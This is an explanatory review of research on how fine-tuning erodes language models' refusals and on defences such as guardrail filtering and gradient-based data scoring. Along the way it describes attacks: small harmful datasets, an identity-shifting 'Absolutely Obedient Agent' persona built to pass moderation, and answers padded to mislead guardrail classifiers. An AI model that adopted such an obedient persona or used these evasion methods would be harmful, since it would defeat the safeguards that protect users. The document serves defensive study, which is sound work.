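# Preserving a language model's refusals during fine-tuning: data filtering, safety examples, guardrail models and prompt templates

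## How fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the text so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The resulting aligned model will explain how to cook pasta but not how to build a bomb. Many organisations then fine-tune an aligned model, which means training it on their own examples to adapt it to their work. Fine-tuning often makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, and this can happen even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

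### Instructions, refusals and the loss

The commonest kind is instruction fine-tuning, which means further training on pairs of instructions and desired answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change in the model's weights that makes this sum smallest:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

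The weights θ are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, Δθ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and m is the number of examples. In example i, the system prompt s is a standing instruction from the developer, u is the user's message and a is the desired answer. The loss, −log p, is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability and shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. If the user asks for the capital of France and the desired answer is "Paris", the loss is 0.69 when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when it gives 0.9. Training lowers the loss, which raises the probability of the answers in the dataset. The sum covers harmful requests only if the dataset contains some.

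Refusal training can use the same loss, with a harmful request as u and a polite refusal as a. Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message inside a prompt template, which is the fixed text and special tokens wrapped around a user's input. A simple template might contain a marker that opens the system prompt, the words "You are a helpful assistant", a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's question, and a marker that opens the answer. The probability in the loss is conditional on all of this text, so it matters whether the template used after training matches the one used during training.

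Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 32 trains two matrices (4,096 by 32, and 32 by 4,096) that together hold about 262,000.

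A guardrail model is a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. For example, it should label a request for a convincing phishing email "unsafe". A provider can run it on training data as well as live conversations. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that get an answer judged harmful. A model that gives harmful answers to 33 out of 330 such requests has an ASR of 10%, and a lower ASR is safer. Another language model usually judges the answers, and researchers disagree about how far to trust its judgments.

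### Who trains what

The typical setting is a fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains an aligned model on it and hosts the result on its own servers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, sets two conditions for a defence. The model should still show little harmful behaviour after enough training on the customer's data, and it should do the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence. The second condition rules out the trivial solution of barely training the model.

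Repeating the safety training after every fine-tuning job to restore refusals would be expensive, because alignment datasets are large. Huang and colleagues add that it may also undo some of what the customer wanted the model to learn. Providers also can't assume they know a customer's intentions. Some customers may want to weaken the model's refusals on purpose, while others may upload a dataset without noticing that it contains a few harmful examples.

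OpenAI is phasing out the self-serve fine-tuning service on which the founding experiment ran. It notified developers of changes to the service on May 7, 2026, and its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide now lists the platform as closed to new users. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company email that a customer quotes in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Developers who download an open-weight model and fine-tune it themselves run the same risk of weakening its refusals.

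### Harmful, identity-shifting and benign data

Qi and colleagues ran their experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through the company's service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public. For testing, they collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is a strict version of attack success rate (ASR) because it counts only answers that scored 5, meaning that the model did what the request asked without any deviation.

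The table shows the harmfulness rate before and after training. The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers used in both training and testing.

| Training data | Examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 10 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Openly harmful | 100 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-shifting (10 passes) | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
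| Benign: Alpaca | about 50,000 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Benign: Dolly | 14,624 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Openly harmful data pair a harmful request with an answer that fulfils it. The researchers drew 10, 50 or 100 such pairs from a red-teaming dataset by the AI company Anthropic and trained each model on them for five passes (epochs) through the data. Ten pairs were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, at a cost of less than $0.20. The ten-pair attack on Llama-2 updated the model's weights five times. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had generalised from a few harmful answers to complying with a broad range of harmful requests.

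Identity-shifting data contain no harmful content but train the model to adopt an unconditionally obedient persona. In ten handwritten dialogues, the model goes by the name AOA, short for Absolutely Obedient Agent. It either restates this identity or announces its obedience in a fixed opening and then carries out a harmless request, such as writing something funny about cats. Before fine-tuning, both models scored 0% for harmful responses even with the persona's system prompt. After ten epochs of training, they mostly complied with harmful requests. The test requests used the same system prompt and set phrasing as the training dialogues, so these figures apply mainly to a customer who built the persona and knows how to invoke it. They are weaker evidence of how the model would respond to other users.

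Such data is designed to get past a guardrail model. Neither OpenAI's moderation classifier nor GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged any of the ten dialogues. Ordinary moderation tools did badly even on the openly harmful set, where OpenAI's classifier caught 17 of the 100 requests and 21 of the 100 answers. GPT-4 caught all 100, so a better filter could catch more of the openly harmful data, but a filter that looks for harmful content can't detect dialogues whose content is harmless, such as a joke about cats.

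Ordinary developers worry about benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful requests or answers. Alpaca is a set of 52,000 general instructions with answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly holds about 15,000 records written by employees of the software company Databricks. Qi and colleagues first removed 1,902 examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly that looked related to safety, to imitate a customer who takes no precautions. Training for one epoch on the remaining data weakened refusals far less than the attacks did, but it weakened them in every combination of model and dataset they tried. In every combination, the models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

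Training settings greatly affected the harmfulness rate. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2's rate was 16.1% with Meta's recommended settings, and 46.4% with a higher learning rate (larger steps) and a batch of 16 examples per update instead of 128. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for five epochs instead of one lowered its rate from 31.8% to 23.0%, perhaps because an overfitted model is also worse at writing harmful answers.

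### Why so little data is enough

Safety training uses thousands or millions of examples, but in this experiment ten could undo most of it. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training changes a model only superficially. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to find out what fails. They used each model as released and made two safer versions, one with 256 extra safety examples and one with about 10,000. Both safer versions began with an ASR of 0%. The researchers then ran full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs.

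The Llama version with 256 extra safety examples had the worst result, rising from 0% to 85.7%. Llama as released rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and the version with 10,000 extra examples reached 59.6%. The extra safety training therefore produced a perfect score before fine-tuning but not much protection afterwards. The three Qwen versions ended between 63.6% and 72.4%. These results did not require hand-picked bad examples, although the choice of benign examples affects how much refusals weaken.

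Guo and colleagues argue that refusals are much more fragile than other abilities, but the results support this only in part. Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the damage was not limited to refusals. When they used LoRA, the same amount of data left MMLU at 68.2% and the attack success rate (ASR) at 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, LoRA's advantage was smaller and the ASR was 44.8%. LoRA does not always preserve refusals better than full fine-tuning. In the 2023 experiment, Llama-2's harmfulness rate after training on Alpaca was 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with full fine-tuning, though the two runs also differed in learning rate and batch size.

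The researchers looked at the model just before it writes the first token of its answer to see what had happened to the refusals. The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state. After the last layer, a final step turns that state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying the same step to the state after any earlier layer, a technique known as the logit lens, gives a rough idea of which answer scores highest at that layer.

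Their measure, the refusal-compliance margin, is the highest score among tokens that tend to open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the highest score among tokens that tend to open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". If "Sorry" scores 12 and "Sure" scores 9, the margin is 3 and the model is about to refuse. A negative margin means it is about to help.

In the aligned model (the version with 10,000 extra examples), the refusal score on harmful requests grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score grew earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never overtook it.

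Guo and colleagues then swapped internal states between the two models. Putting the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model, at the position of the first answer token, restored 96.9% of the lost margin, and the reverse swap turned the aligned model's margin negative. The 96.9% figure is weak evidence for their account, because the state after the last layer already contains everything the earlier layers contributed, and only the scoring step comes after it. Swapping it should therefore transfer nearly the whole difference, wherever the difference arose. Swaps at earlier layers transferred less, which better supports their account because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's late layers help suppress refusal.

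A simpler test supports the same conclusion. The researchers made the fine-tuned model begin its answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing its weights. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. This suggests that fine-tuning had not erased what the model knew about refusing, since a short phrase should not otherwise bring so much of it back. A few safety examples also restore refusals.

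They also offer a geometric explanation of why small changes can do this. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the KL divergence between the aligned model's answers to harmful requests and the changed model's answers is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where F, the Fisher matrix, records how sensitive those answers are to a change in each direction. If most of the sensitivity lies in a few directions, even a small step along one of them can alter refusals a great deal. In the starting model, the single most sensitive direction in each part of the network carried on average 49% of the sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After the 100 benign examples, peak sensitivity in an output matrix of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for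 refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions.

The last two numbers may partly be a result of weakened refusals rather than a cause. The estimate of F uses the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal (how steeply it changes as the weights change), and this gradient tends to be larger when the refusal has become unlikely for any reason. The concentration of sensitivity in a few directions is harder to explain this way, since it was present before any benign fine-tuning.

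Guo's team tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters, and its findings are compatible with theirs. Benign fine-tuning suppressed refusals, but a simple linear classifier reading the models' internal states could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The models still represent a request as harmful even when they answer it, so protecting refusals may take less work than if fine-tuning had erased that information.

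### The same recipe, very different damage

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends on the dataset. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with worked solutions. The model still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts afterwards. When they trained the same model on Alpaca with the same recipe, it refused 49.6%.

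One plausible reason Alpaca weakens refusals more than maths data is that its examples resemble harmful requests in form. Each is a plain-language instruction followed immediately by a compliant answer, so training on them makes the model more likely to comply from the first token of its reply. Worked solutions to maths problems have less effect on how the model begins its reply to a request for malware. Nobody has established this as the cause, and it cannot be the full explanation, because maths data do weaken some models' refusals.

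Heimann and Jacob trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA on 2,000 GSM8K problems for one epoch and repeated the run five times with fresh samples. On average, refusals fell from 95.5% to 81.0% on 420 harmful prompts and from 19.8% to 7.3% on 350 harmless ones. The drop on harmless prompts was partly an improvement, because many of them resemble harmful prompts and refusing them for that reason is over-refusal. The gap between the two rates, which roughly measures how well the model separates the two kinds of prompt, fell only from 75.7 to 73.7 points. The model had mostly become less likely to refuse in general, which the refusal rate on harmful prompts alone would not have shown.

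*RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method that preserves refusals, also tests standard LoRA training on GSM8K. The standard training caused substantial safety losses in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-2B, although smaller ones than training on harmful data did. A developer therefore cannot assume that refusals will survive just because the dataset contains only arithmetic. The outcome depends on the dataset, the model and the training settings, so the only way to know is to test the model after training.

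### Where protections can intervene

Many protections can be grouped by which part of the fine-tuning loss they change. Filtering removes an example's term from the sum if a guardrail model flags the example or a score predicts that it will weaken refusals. Rewriting keeps the example but replaces its answer a with one closer to what the aligned model would have written. Safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal or a safe answer, add terms to the sum. Weighting methods multiply the loss on each example or token by a number, which may come from a guardrail model, so that risky material counts for less. Prompt methods change s, for instance by fine-tuning without a safety prompt (an instruction that tells the model to be safe) and adding one when the model goes into use. Other defences work on the model itself. Huang and colleagues, who sort defences by when they act, include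 one group that hardens the model before the customer's data arrive and another that repairs the weights after training.

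## Removing harmful examples with moderation and guardrail classifiers

The most direct protection is to remove harmful examples from a customer's data before training. This requires no change to the model or the training procedure, and in experiments it has worked better than several more elaborate methods. Its success depends on the classifier that identifies the harmful examples, because even a few that it misses can weaken a model's refusals.

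### Scores and thresholds

A filter scores every training example, compares the score with a threshold, drops the examples that fail and passes the rest on to training. The scores often come from a guardrail model such as Meta's Llama Guard or IBM's Granite Guardian, which reads a request together with its answer. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) gives a formula that turns the guardrail's raw scores for the labels "safe" and "unsafe" into v, an estimate of the probability that the text is safe:

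$$v=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{safe}}-z_{\text{unsafe}})}}$$

If "safe" scores 1 and "unsafe" scores 3, v is about 0.12. The provider chooses a threshold τ and drops every example whose v falls below it. Choosing whichever label scores higher amounts to setting τ at 0.5. In the fine-tuning loss, the filter works as a switch k on each example's term:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} k_i\left[-\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i,u_i];\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)\right],\qquad k_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_i\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{if } v_i<\tau\end{cases}$$

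Researchers call this method rejection sampling. A moderation classifier can fill the same role. OpenAI's Moderation API, for instance, scores a text in several categories of harm and returns an overall label that a filter can use directly.

The classifier's input should include the answer as well as the request. A filter based only on requests would throw out a request for a bomb recipe followed by a refusal, which is a safety example that a provider would want to keep.

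Raising τ makes the filter stricter, which lowers the false negative rate (the share of harmful examples that the classifier passes as safe) but also removes more harmless examples. If a dataset contains 9,500 harmless examples and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, 95 are lost. That hardly matters if they are spread evenly over the dataset, but it matters a great deal if they all concern the subject the customer wants the model to learn. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes such a case. Ayala's organisation wanted to fine-tune a model as a classifier, but Microsoft's service rejected the job because some of the data triggered its check for violence. Removing those examples would not have solved the problem, because the model needed them to learn the task.

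### What fine-tuning services screen

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in its November 2025 version, describes checks before and after training for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level, the whole job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the finished model and blocks deployment if harmful answers in those categories are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails either check. Microsoft (2026) added new training options to the service in April.

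The four categories omit malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, the subjects on which Qi and colleagues' models complied most readily after benign fine-tuning. A dataset of phishing emails might therefore pass both checks, unless Microsoft runs others that it does not document.

OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail. The list is broader than Microsoft's and includes propaganda and advice on committing crimes. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, the company runs these checks on all fine-tuned models.

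OpenAI's fine-tuning guide does not mention screening uploaded files, but at least one customer has reported having a file rejected. In the forum post *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the customer quotes an error message saying that the file contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tries to create outputs that violate them. The customer had already run every example through the public Moderation API, which flagged none. If the post is accurate, OpenAI screens files with a different tool or different settings. The words "too many" also suggest that it accepts files with some flagged examples. These checks now affect a shrinking group of customers, because since July 2, 2026 OpenAI has accepted new fine-tuning jobs only from organisations that used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

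In its customer guidance *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends that organisations set up alerts for jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and sensitive information in training files.

Microsoft and OpenAI reject a whole job, whereas in the experiments below, filters delete the flagged examples and the model is trained on the rest. An honest customer whose job is rejected learns that something is wrong with the data. Both approaches still let harmful examples into training when the classifier misses them.

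### What a few missed examples do

*Shape it Up!* tests how much those missed examples matter. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, for ten epochs on PureBad, the wholly harmful dataset from Qi and colleagues' experiment, to imitate a customer who uploads nothing else. They then gave the model harmful requests from AdvBench and from HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' set of 330 instructions. The safety score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged safe, so here higher is better.

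| Training data | Harmful examples missed | AdvBench safety score | HEx-PHI safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 90.19% | 75.45% |
| PureBad, no filter | – | 3.27% | 4.85% |
| PureBad, Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 79.23% | 56.36% |
| PureBad, Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 56.35% | 40.61% |
| Mixed answers, Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 34% | 14.81% | 3.63% |
| Mixed answers, Llama Guard-3-8B | 22% | 26.92% | 19.09% |

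Without a filter, the model lost nearly all its refusals. Filtering with Granite Guardian, which missed 3% of the harmful examples, kept the AdvBench score at 79.23%. With Llama Guard, which missed 18%, the score was 56.35%. Llama Guard is the larger of the two, so size is a poor guide when choosing a guardrail. Part of the difference may arise because each guardrail learned its own definition of unsafe content, and Llama Guard's definition may allow some of the examples counted here as misses.

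These percentages probably rest on very few examples. Qi and colleagues' largest openly harmful set had 100 pairs. If PureBad is that set, Granite Guardian let through three examples, and ten epochs of training on those three lowered the model's scores by 11 points on AdvBench and 19 on HEx-PHI. The filtered runs would also have involved very little training. The model's general knowledge barely changed (47.26% on MMLU, against 47.54% before), but this is weak evidence about whether a filter interferes with a customer's real task.

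A more realistic test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 5% of the examples replaced by ones from PureBad. Fine-tuning on this mix without a filter brought the AdvBench score down to 4.23%. With Granite Guardian as the filter, the score was 55.19%, and the model solved 34.65% of the maths test problems, slightly more than the 32.98% without filtering. The filter therefore did not harm performance on the customer's task, although maths problems are unusually easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

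The 55.19% score is puzzling because it is well below the 79.23% that the same guardrail achieved on wholly harmful data. This is possibly because the model also trained on the maths problems, which a content filter isn't meant to remove. Heimann and Jacob found that maths data alone weakened a Qwen model's refusals, and the same may have happened here. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the harmful examples the filter missed. A related run used nine parts maths problems, one part harmful examples and one part trusted safety examples. With the same filter, the AdvBench score was 94.23%, so safety examples may make up for much of what a filter misses.

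### From miss rates to numbers of examples

A miss rate of 3% sounds low, but the number of harmful examples left in the data also depends on how many there were at the start. Take a dataset of 10,000 examples, of which 500 are harmful, the same 5% share as in the maths test:

$$500\times 0.03=15\qquad\qquad 500\times 0.18=90$$

*Shape it Up!* reports miss rates on PureBad for five guardrails. Three versions of Granite Guardian missed 3% each, and two versions of Llama Guard missed 15% and 18%. Out of 500 harmful examples, a 3% miss rate leaves 15 and an 18% miss rate leaves 90. Both numbers are in the range that did serious damage in Qi and colleagues' experiment, where 10 harmful examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A guardrail would have to miss less than 2% to leave fewer than 10.

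Missed examples can weaken refusals even on subjects they don't cover. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes in a policy brief on the experiment that the loss of refusals is broad. A filter that catches every example about weapons but misses a few about fraud could therefore still leave the model readier to help with weapons.

In the 2023 attacks, Qi and colleagues trained on harmful examples alone, so every update pushed the model towards compliance. In the worked example, the filtered dataset would contain 15 harmful examples among about 9,500 harmless ones, a share of 0.16%. With eight examples per update, one epoch would take about 1,190 updates, and at most 15 of them would include a harmful example. The harmless examples might dilute the damage, although data such as Alpaca would cause some too. The 5% maths test shows that 5% is far too high for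 this model, but it does not show whether 0.16% would be safe.

If the damage depends on the number of harmful examples, a filter with a fixed miss rate protects less well as datasets grow. With 100,000 examples and the same 5% share of harmful ones, the better guardrail would leave 150 harmful examples in the data. If the damage depends on their share, dataset size makes no difference. A provider can't tell which is true from the guardrail's miss rate alone, which is a good reason to test the finished model, as Microsoft and OpenAI do.

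### Answers that mix harmful and harmless text

A guardrail usually gives one label to a whole example, but an answer can contain both harmful and harmless text. If the filter keeps such an answer, the model trains on the harmful part, and if the filter drops it, the customer loses the harmless part.

To measure the effect, the researchers added harmless-sounding text to the answers in PureBad, making one version of the dataset to mislead Granite Guardian and another to mislead Llama Guard. Granite Guardian's miss rate rose from 3% to 34%, and the AdvBench score after training fell from 79.23% to 14.81%. The HEx-PHI score was 3.63%, the same as after training on the same data with no filter. Applied to the 500 harmful examples above, a 34% miss rate would leave 170. The researchers wrote the added text to mislead a classifier, so an ordinary customer's mixed answers may get through less often.

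Llama Guard-3-8B's false negative rate rose only from 18% to 22%, yet the AdvBench score fell from 56.35% to 26.92%. The increase in missed examples seems too small to explain such a drop. The mixed answers that got through may have been more damaging than the plain ones, or the difference may partly reflect chance variation between training runs. In either case, the false negative rate alone does not predict how safe the trained model will be.

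The misleading text worked best against the guardrail family it was written for. On the version aimed at Granite Guardian, Llama Guard-3-8B missed 19%, almost the same as on plain PureBad. A provider could therefore run one guardrail from each family and drop whatever either one flags. On that version, the pair would miss at most 19%, compared with 34% for Granite Guardian-3.1-2B alone. The pair would also drop more harmless examples, since it would combine both guardrails' false alarms. A newer Granite Guardian model with 5 billion parameters missed 14% by itself.

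*Shape it Up!* instead proposes weighting the parts of an answer separately during training so that the harmful parts count for less.

### Openly harmful data and identity-shifting data

In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested content filters on identity-shifting data, which may lack the harmful content that classifiers could detect in the earlier examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 examples of summarising dialogues, mixed with 100 examples from one of three sources: LATharm, which pairs harmful questions with answers that comply; a red-teaming dataset from Anthropic, which contains toxic conversations; or identity-shifting examples like those of Qi and colleagues. The filters removed whatever OpenAI's Moderation API or Llama Guard labelled harmful.

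The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), so lower is better. The identity-shifting figures are averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Filter | LATharm | Anthropic red-teaming | Identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% ± 11.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75% | 21% | 29% ± 13.5 |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% ± 25.4 |

On LATharm, Llama Guard brought the ASR almost down to the original model's 4%, while OpenAI Moderation left it at 75%. Moderation's poor result fits the 2023 experiment, in which OpenAI's classifier missed most of the openly harmful data. The result also depended on the customer's task. When Hu and colleagues kept the 100 LATharm examples but replaced the summaries with other data, the ASR with Moderation ranged from 52% for maths problems to 98% for easy science questions. The harmless data, or chance, evidently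 had a large effect on how much the missed examples raised the ASR. On the red-teaming data, the ASR was low even without a filter, and with only 100 test questions the differences between the rows could be noise.

Llama Guard looks far better here than in the experiment on the 1-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues do not report how many harmful examples it missed, so it is unclear whether it caught nearly all of LATharm or the 1,000 summaries diluted the few it missed. The experiments also differed in model size, form of fine-tuning and number of epochs.

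The ranking reverses with identity-shifting data, where the ASR was 29% with Moderation and 53% with Llama Guard. Hu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and it may be due to chance. Across five runs with each filter, the results varied so much that the ranges overlap, and the 24-point gap is a little under two standard errors. The method of counting successes probably didn't cause the reversal. Hu and colleagues counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which could include harmless answers, but GPT-4.1's harmfulness ratings put the two filters in the same order.

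Moderation cut the ASR from 75% to 29%, a drop too large to put down to chance, but it is unclear why it helped. In a plot by Hu and colleagues, the Moderation scores of the identity-shifting examples looked just like those of benign data, and OpenAI's classifier had flagged no such dialogues in 2023. Perhaps it flagged some of the 100 examples in the newer set, and removing those was enough to weaken the attack. Knowing how many examples each filter removed would answer the question, but *GradShield* does not report this.

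Neither filter kept the ASR close to the original model's 0% on this test. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that data can pass such filters if each example is designed to look harmless. Hu and colleagues therefore propose a filter that estimates how training on an example would affect the model's refusals, regardless of how harmful the example looks.

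## Scoring examples by their effect on the model

A training example can weaken a model's refusals even if it contains nothing harmful. Each training step changes the model's weights to make the example's answer more likely. The model uses the same weights for every request, so training it to answer "Suggest five gifts for a teacher" with a numbered list can also make it more likely to answer a request for a bomb recipe the same way. A content filter can't detect this because it checks only the text. Other filters use the model's internal states or gradients to estimate which examples would weaken its refusals.

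### Finding the most damaging harmless examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) developed two early scores of this kind in *What is in Your Safe Data?* and used them to find damaging examples rather than remove them. They filtered out entries with harmful content or refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, searched the rest for the 100 examples most likely to weaken Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, and fine-tuned the model on those 100 alone.

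Representation matching summarizes each example by the model's final internal state at the last token of the answer, which is a long list of numbers. It then picks the harmless examples whose states point in nearly the same direction as those of known harmful examples. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

Gradient matching compares the changes that training would make. The gradient of an example's loss, ∇ℓ, is the direction in the space of weights in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way. After one step of size η on example z, which moves the weights from θ to θ′, the loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

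$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. If z is a list of holiday tips and z′ is a harmful answer, a positive value means training on the tips makes the harmful answer more likely.

Similarity to harmful examples turned out to be a poor guide by itself. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by it, training on the 100 highest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 46.6%, but the 100 lowest-scoring ones gave 53.1%. The ranking improved greatly when they also compared each example with safe answers to the same harmful requests:

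$$\text{score}(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Here g(z) is the example's gradient, g_harm is the average gradient over ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and g_safe is the average over the same ten requests with safe answers. A high score means training on the example pushes the model towards the harmful answers and away from the safe ones. The researchers computed the gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

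The table shows the ASR on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, averaged over five runs. An attack counts as successful only if GPT-3.5 gave the answer the worst harmfulness score, 5 out of 5. The ASR was 0% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 highest by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 highest by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
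| 100 lowest by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave an ASR of 65.8%, so the worst 100 examples in Alpaca did about as much damage. The Alpaca examples also damaged models that weren't used to select them. On Llama-3-8B, the set chosen by representation raised the ASR to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. On Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%. Some of the risk therefore comes from the data, not just from how one model responds to it.

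### Lists and maths problems

Many of the examples the two scores selected were lists or maths problems. Representation matching's top examples from Alpaca all had answers written as lists or bullet points, such as five ways to motivate yourself. Gradient matching selected a wider mix, including sums and unit conversions.

He and colleagues then tested the formats directly, picking examples by keyword instead of by either score. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples gave an ASR of 39.4%, and 100 random maths examples gave 56.3%. They also rewrote the answers to random Alpaca examples as lists, in some cases by doing little more than adding "1." at the start, and the ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is their best evidence that format matters, because the instructions stayed the same. They suggest that such data shift the start of the model's reply from "I'm sorry, but" to something like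 "1. The first step is".

The maths result is harder to generalise. Fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K problems gave an average ASR of 41.0%, far higher than fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples. But in Heimann and Jacob's experiment on a small Llama model, Alpaca did far more damage than GSM8K. The models and training settings differed, so neither dataset is reliably the safer choice.

Results on GSM8K also showed a weakness in representation matching. Fine-tuning on the 100 problems it ranked as most dangerous gave an ASR of 18.3%, while the 100 it ranked as safest gave 47.3%. Gradient matching got the order right, with 53.4% for its most dangerous 100 and 19.4% for its safest. One likely reason for the difference is that representation matching uses the model's internal state, which describes the example but not the direction in which training on it would move the weights.

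### Learned rankings and sensitive layers

*SEAL* (2024) replaces a fixed score with a ranker that learns which examples to favour. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranker as learning by bilevel optimisation, which places one training problem inside another. The inner problem fits the model to the customer's data, with the ranker setting each example's weight. The outer problem adjusts the ranker so that the resulting model does well on a trusted safety dataset. The provider then drops the examples the ranker scores lowest.

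With this design, nobody has to specify in advance what makes an example risky, but it takes a lot of computation and depends on the safety dataset. Li and colleagues needed six hours on eight GPUs to filter Alpaca for Llama-3.1-8B, and they trained a new ranker for every combination of model and dataset. Their safety dataset had more than 100,000 examples, and they suspect that some of these examples weaken refusals, which may help explain SEAL's mixed results in other groups' tests.

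SAFT (Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning), another filter from 2024, uses a threshold to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. According to Hu and colleagues, this threshold is fixed and chosen on held-out validation data. They consider this impractical for a fine-tuning service because the provider would have to label part of every customer's dataset.

Li and colleagues' own filter, LARF, is a form of representation matching that needs less computation. It uses the internal state at the layer that most affects refusals, instead of the last layer. To find that layer, the researchers had a language model write 110 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to "kill time". They made one layer's weights at a time 10% or 20% larger, then smaller by the same amount, and counted the refusals each time. In Llama-3-8B, the 13th layer had the largest effect. The difference in refusals divided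 by the size of the change was 370, which corresponds to 37 more refusals at 10% or 74 more at 20%.

LARF then scores each training example by its state r at that layer:

$$\text{score}=\text{sim}(r,\,r_{\text{unsafe}})-\text{sim}(r,\,r_{\text{safe}})$$

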